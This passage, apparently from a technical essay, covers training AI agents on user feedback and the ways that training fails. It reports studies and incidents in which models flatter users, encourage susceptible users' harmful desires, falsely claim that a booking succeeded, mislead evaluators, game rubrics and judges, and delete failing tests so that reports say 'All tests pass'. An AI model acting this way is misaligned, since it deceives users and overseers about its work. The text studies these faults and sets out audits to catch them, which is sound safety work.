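*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. A model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there.

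One version of the experiment used a separate model as the judge, which read only the user's request and reaction. In one case, it gave full marks to an attempt in which a shopper who wanted loafers received nothing, thanked the agent warmly and left. Three of the five agents trained this way learned to give up before buying anything. Their scores fell to 3 or less after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three failures like the loafers case.

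A judge's small error rate does the most harm when the agent is weak. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of successful attempts and only 3% of failures. Failures make up about 3% of what the agent learns from if it succeeds 60% of the time, but 31% if it succeeds 10% of the time, because there are many more failures for the judge to accept by mistake.

Kongsilp's next judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It accepted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of the five agents trained with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their training examples were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them.

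Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help if the users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database where the agent made its changes. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

Larger models may not collapse so easily. Kongsilp scripted the shoppers' behaviour, and the agent mostly had to learn to finish a purchase. But what users write is an uneven source of training data for larger models too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training a model on the content of users' feedback, in addition to whether it was positive or negative, improved its performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

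A team can check users' reactions against something the users don't control by having reviewers inspect a random sample of runs that ended with the user thanking the agent and measure how many had failed. If many had, the team should train only on explicit approval from users who opened the result.

### Memory or weights

A team can also save a correction as a note for the agent to read next time, without changing the weights. This is usually the better choice for one person's preferences because the note takes effect at once, the user can read and change it, and it doesn't affect anyone else's agent. OpenClaw-RL's separate results support this, because training a model for one user required eight GPUs and was on average no faster than Mem0.

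Notes also work well for facts that apply to only one project, such as its date format, and facts that will soon change, such as who has permission to delete tests this month.

Training becomes worthwhile when many users make the same correction and that correction describes a skill. If hundreds of people complain that the agent edits code before reading the configuration, few of them will want to write a note about it, and new users shouldn't have to. At 30 tokens each, 200 notes also add 6,000 tokens to every request, and the agent may still overlook the one that matters. Wang and colleagues point out that changing the weights adds nothing to the prompt.

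Saved notes and training can work in sequence. The agent saves every correction as a note for the user who made it, and the team trains on a correction only after enough unrelated users have made it independently. This delays learning but offers some protection against deliberate sabotage. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that trains on them directly. If a bad correction stays in a note, it harms only the user who made it, rather than everyone who uses the shared model.

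### Consent and privacy

People who click a heart or undo an edit may not realise they are training a model. Han and colleagues report that an internal review board at Meta approved their study as posing minimal risk, and that they analysed de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent in their technical post, though users wouldn't look there for the terms.

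Removing names from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous. A user may describe their illness or their employer, and a coding agent reads files that can contain passwords, unreleased products and other people's data. The person who agrees to the training may not own any of this information, so when an agent is used at work, the employer has to agree as well as the employee.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. If that basis is consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In many situations, people can also ask the company to erase their data.

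Deleting a stored note is simple, but removing a user's influence from a model's weights is difficult. A model released every five hours is updated 144 times in 30 days. If someone asks after a month for their data to be removed, the company can delete the logs, but the only certain way to remove the data's influence is to go back to the version before that person's first conversation and repeat the later updates without their data. Hardly any company would do this for a single request. It therefore makes sense to ask for consent before any training happens, separately from the general terms, and to let people refuse without losing access to the product.

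Training on the user's own device keeps the data there. This is one of Kongsilp's reasons for studying such small models, and the whole system in that experiment fitted on one GPU. But the results on fading show that one user may not provide enough clear reactions to learn from. The trained model also contains the user's habits and private information, and Wang and colleagues describe such a model as an attractive target for attackers.

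### When the reaction comes hours later

Composer currently receives a reaction within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

Longer tasks make it harder to keep the data on-policy. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the version that did the work is already out of date when the user responds. A standard correction weights each run by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the version that did. This weight becomes unstable over many steps because small differences compound. If the current model is 10% more likely to take each of the 20 actions in run B, the run's weight is 1.1²⁰, or nearly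 seven. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about an eighth. PPO's limits prevent the largest of these updates, but the model then learns less from the late reaction.

The company could wait for users' reactions and release new versions less often, which keeps the data on-policy but slows the loop. Or it could score the steps as they happen, as OpenClaw-RL does with tool outputs, and add the user's verdict when it arrives. The second approach is more practical for tasks that last a day, as long as the early scores don't reward commands just for running without an error. Showing users a short record of the riskier steps, such as deleted files, would also help, because someone who returns after eight hours won't read everything the agent did.

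Some consequences appear only after a user's visit has ended. The test deleted in run A may not matter until three weeks later, when a customer receives an invoice with the wrong date. By then, a training loop that updates the model every five hours has made about a hundred updates, some of which may have reinforced the deletion. A team can't delay training three weeks to judge every edit, but it can keep its logs long enough to trace such a failure to the run that caused it, and add that run to the tests every new version must pass before release.

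## How the training goes wrong and how to find out

A test built from an old failure catches only faults that somebody has already noticed. Some faults are harder to notice because they raise the scores the team is watching. An agent can learn to please its users, or to look good to people who see only part of its work. It can also exploit the mistakes of a reward model or of a language model that judges in place of people.

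### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

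According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

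Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while signals that favour agreement score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If those signals have a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total score when $0.5w>0.2(1-w)$, which means $w$ above about 29%. Two changes that each add 15% would pass when tested separately, but together they would bring $w$ to 30%, enough for the flattering reply to score higher.

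OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems. The A/B test used thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the signal the model had trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

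OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception and sycophancy block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and consider an earlier trial with volunteers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so we don't know how much of the change that data caused.

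### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In OpenAI's case, the flattery was widespread enough for the public to notice within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a version that would be harder to spot. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

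In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them for encouraging the desire. The user descriptions contained hints about which group each user belonged to. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. This policy earns the highest possible reward because it satisfies both groups.

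In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, a behaviour the filter missed more often. Filtering reduced harm in some of the other settings. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

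Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they showed none at all. Random spot checks can also miss the fault. If one conversation in 50 concerns a harmful desire and 2% of those involve a susceptible user, the fault appears in one conversation in 2,500. A reviewer would have to read about 7,500 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

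Sending the same request from different users and comparing the replies is more efficient. A team could give a coding agent the date bug twice, once from a user who reads every changed file and once from a user who only asks whether the tests pass. If the agent deletes the test only for the second user, it has learned which users it can fool. Removing hints about the user from the agent's input would make this harder to learn, but would also remove useful personalisation.

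The researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences themselves, so the experiment shows how training affects behaviour towards such users but doesn't measure how common they are. Each conversation had only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than the shorter version, so the results are weaker evidence about long-running agents.

### Do people become worse judges after RLHF?

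Paid evaluators have less reason than users to reward flattery, but they can still be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's work before and after RLHF. One group had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long story, with the story available. The other group, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

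| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained models' work, although it was hardly more often correct. In the first row, their judgements became less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

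Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but a later reanalysis by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (who also worked on the study of simulated users) casts serious doubt on that. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments more persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

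The reanalysis repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When the researchers shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one of these choices. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

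The reanalysis didn't repeat the human study, so the error rates in the table still describe how people judged those particular outputs. They are poor evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model have the information they need, but a reward based on too little information is a realistic problem for agents.

### An evaluator who reads only the final report

Suppose a reviewer never opens the changed files and reads only the agent's final report. Runs A and B both end with "All tests pass". Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such a person. They assume that the reviewer scores a run by guessing what probably happened. If ξ is the run, $O(\xi)$ what the reviewer sees of it, $B$ their beliefs and $G$ the true value of a run, the apparent value is

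$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}B(\xi'\mid O(\xi))\,G(\xi').$$

Suppose a real repair is worth 1, a deleted test −2, and an honest report that the agent couldn't find the fault 0. If the reviewer thinks that 10% of passing reports hide a deletion, every passing report looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. So when the agent can't find the fault, the reviewer prefers the passing report it gets by deleting the test (0.7) to an admission of failure (0). Training on this reviewer's choices teaches the agent to delete the test. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent makes the reviewer overestimate the value of its work.

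A suspicious reviewer causes a different problem. If they think half of all passing reports hide a deletion, a passing report looks worth −0.5, even when the repair is real. The agent can prove its honesty with a long log, but suppose having to read it lowers the repair's value to the reviewer by 0.4. The repair now both is and looks worth 0.6, so training favours the log over a short report that would have been worth 1 but looked worth −0.5. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse in order to avoid being underestimated.

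Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two faults must appear whenever the policy that looks best to the reviewer isn't actually the best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees. It covers ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons and methods such as DPO, so more data from the same reviewer won't help.

Modelling the reviewer's beliefs helps in some cases. A learner that knew those beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulated tests, while the ordinary learner found it in none. But the learner can't recover information that is missing from the feedback. To the 10% reviewer, a passing report looks worth 0.7 whether repairs are worth 1 and deletions −2, or repairs are worth 0.5 and deletions 2.5. If the reviewer never sees the difference between repairs and deletions, the learner can't work out from their comparisons whether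 they like or dislike deletions.

The straightforward remedy is to show reviewers more of the run, or to combine many quick judgements with a few slower ones from reviewers who have full access.

### Runs that take too long to review

Full access is of limited use if nobody has time to read the run. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

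A task that takes a person sixteen hours fills two working days. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes per program, about 1% of that time. Checking work is usually faster than doing it, but even if review takes only a tenth as long, each run needs 96 minutes. One person could review five runs a day and would need more than a day and a half for a GRPO group of eight. An agent may also finish the task much faster than a person would, so runs can accumulate faster than the reviewer can check them.

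People can review only a small sample of long runs. A team could choose some at random, to estimate how often faults occur, and others because they contain a risky action, such as deleting a file. Splitting the work into smaller pieces also helps if someone can check the result of each piece separately.

### Pushing a reward model beyond its data

The Pong agent's endless rallies showed that a reward model can fail on behaviour its training data didn't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, is the standard measurement of this problem. In place of people, the researchers used a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

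They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting model. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for the gold score as

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it peaks at about 1.79, when the divergence is 20. It falls to 1.54 at a divergence of 50, about the same as at 5, and to 0.79 at 100. By then more than half of the improvement is gone, while the reward model's own score may be higher than ever.

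The drift penalty in RLHF didn't solve this. In the 2022 experiments, it raised the imitation's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. A larger policy performed better overall, but its performance peaked at about the same divergence and it was over-optimised about as much.

Training without a separate reward model can also lead to over-optimisation. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

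In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the number of comparisons to the formula for the curve. They labelled the data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A team could use such a formula to help decide whether to buy more comparisons or stop training earlier. But there is no gold model when the feedback comes from real people, so the team would need a separate set of careful judgements to find the peak.

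The symptom is a reward that keeps climbing while careful judgements of the agent's runs level off or become less favourable. The simplest remedy is to keep the version of the policy from before the decline. To improve further, the team can collect new comparisons on the current policy's runs, as Christiano and colleagues did, or combine several reward models so that the policy has to exploit errors in all of them to gain reward it hasn't earned.

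### Over-optimising rubrics and step scores

Writing the criteria down doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on rubrics and compared it with the original model. Strong model judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared the answers without them. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were wordier, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics rewarded coverage more directly than they penalised those faults, so a better judge couldn't have fixed the problem.

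*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests rubric-trained models on tasks unlike those in training and reports the same rise and fall as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This could backfire for a rule such as "deletes no tests". If the rule is missing from a quarter of the training steps, those steps reward run A for its deletion, so such bans should apply at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training, and the two methods can be combined.

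Step scores give a policy more chances to exploit scoring errors. Suppose an agent has four equally good options at each of 20 steps, so its choices don't affect the quality of the work, and each option's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent always takes the option with the highest score, its total score rises by an average of about 1.03 per step, or 20.6 over the run. If it instead completes four runs with random choices and keeps the one with the highest total, its score rises by an average of only about 4.6.

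Real errors are correlated. A reward model may overrate the same kind of step every time, which is worse than making independent errors. A team can check for this by sorting steps by score and asking people to judge the highest-scoring ones. If "runs the test suite again" is near the top, the agent may soon run the suite after every edit.

### When a model judges in place of people

Since people can't read every run, many teams let a language model judge them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

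$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}.$$

Noise mostly averages out over many runs, but bias doesn't. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers or confident claims, training can raise the score by teaching the agent to produce more of them, while quality stays the same or falls.

Confident claims can mislead a judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on a judge's scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge often gave these answers high scores. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83. A coding agent could do the same by writing "I checked the configuration file" in its report, so the judge should look for the command that opened the file.

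*AgentRewardBench* (2025), by Lù and colleagues, is the main comparison of model judges with human experts on agent tasks. It compares the verdicts of 12 model judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge was best on every type of task. The experts disagreed with even the better judges on about 30% of the runs those judges called successful. Programmed checks made the opposite mistake and rejected many runs that the experts considered successful. Newer judges are probably better than these models from early 2025, but that doesn't show whether they stay accurate once a policy trains against them.

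The 84% agreement in *PRO-Step* looks better, but a single percentage can hide the errors that matter. Suppose experts accept 80 of 100 runs and reject 20, while a judge accepts 77 of the good runs and 13 of the bad ones. The judge agrees with the experts 84% of the time, yet it misses 13 of the 20 bad runs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

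Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.84, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Kappa is therefore 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The judge's agreement with the experts can also fall during training. The judge in this example accepts 65% of bad runs. If training made the policy produce only bad runs of the same kind, the judge would agree with the experts only on the 35% it rejects, down from 84% agreement before. A team should therefore measure agreement again on runs from each new version of the policy. It should also use different judges for training and evaluation, although two models can share a bias.

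### An audit in four steps

The audit starts with **a held-out set of tasks** that is never used in training. For each new version of the agent, people judge its runs on these tasks without a tight time limit. They should see every command, every changed file and the user's messages, but not the reward. If the agent deletes tests in 5% of its runs, a random sample of 60 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Judging 60 runs at 96 minutes each takes one person 12 working days, so teams with very long tasks will have to use smaller samples or accept slower releases.

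The reviewers of run A would see the blind edit and the deletion and mark the run as a failure, even though its outcome reward is 1.

At least two reviewers should judge some of the runs independently. If they often disagree, the instructions may be unclear or the reviewers may have different priorities. When they disagree on a run, no model judge can match both of them. The team can then compare the reviewers' verdicts with those of the reward model, the model judge and ordinary users. It should report the share of bad runs that each accepts, as well as overall agreement. A short reason for each verdict makes disagreements easier to resolve.

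Judges with the same blind spot will agree with each other. The test suite, a user who reads only the final report and a model judge that relies on the report would all accept run A. Only someone who sees the changed files would reject it. From that disagreement, the team could tell that the problem is what the judges can see, and that adding more judges who read only the report wouldn't help.

**The third check is whether runs with higher scores have better outcomes.** The outcomes have to be measured by something the agent can't change and hasn't trained on. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the reward depended on two easy tests, but each problem had 34 tests on average, so the researchers could detect programs that passed only the easy ones. A team can plot scores and outcomes for every saved version of the agent. If the scores rise while the outcomes fall, training has gone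 past the point where outcomes were best.

This check is easy for run A. The team copies the agent's code into a clean folder, restores the original test suite and runs it. The deleted date test fails, so the outcome is a failure even though the run got a perfect score. Later evidence, such as a customer's complaint about an invoice, can reveal faults that the original tests never covered. Once the team starts using one of these outcomes as a reward, it needs a new one for the audit.

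Finally, the team should track how often the agent asks a question, edits a file or stops without finishing. This is how Cursor discovered that Composer was avoiding edits. None of these rates has a correct value, but a sudden change between versions needs an explanation. The team should also break the rates down by task difficulty and user type. Otherwise, an increase in questions on easy tasks could hide a decrease on hard ones, and a change that affects 2% of users would hardly move the average.

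Run A alone wouldn't stand out here, since deleting a file is sometimes legitimate. Over thousands of runs, the team might see more edits to test files, fewer questions before deletions and fewer honest reports of failure, especially on hard tasks.

The team should decide in advance which results can stop a release. OpenAI had to choose between a warning from its expert testers and good results from its users when a new version was ready to launch. For the date-fixing agent, the rule could be that one confirmed unauthorised deletion in the held-out set blocks the release, however many users like the new version.
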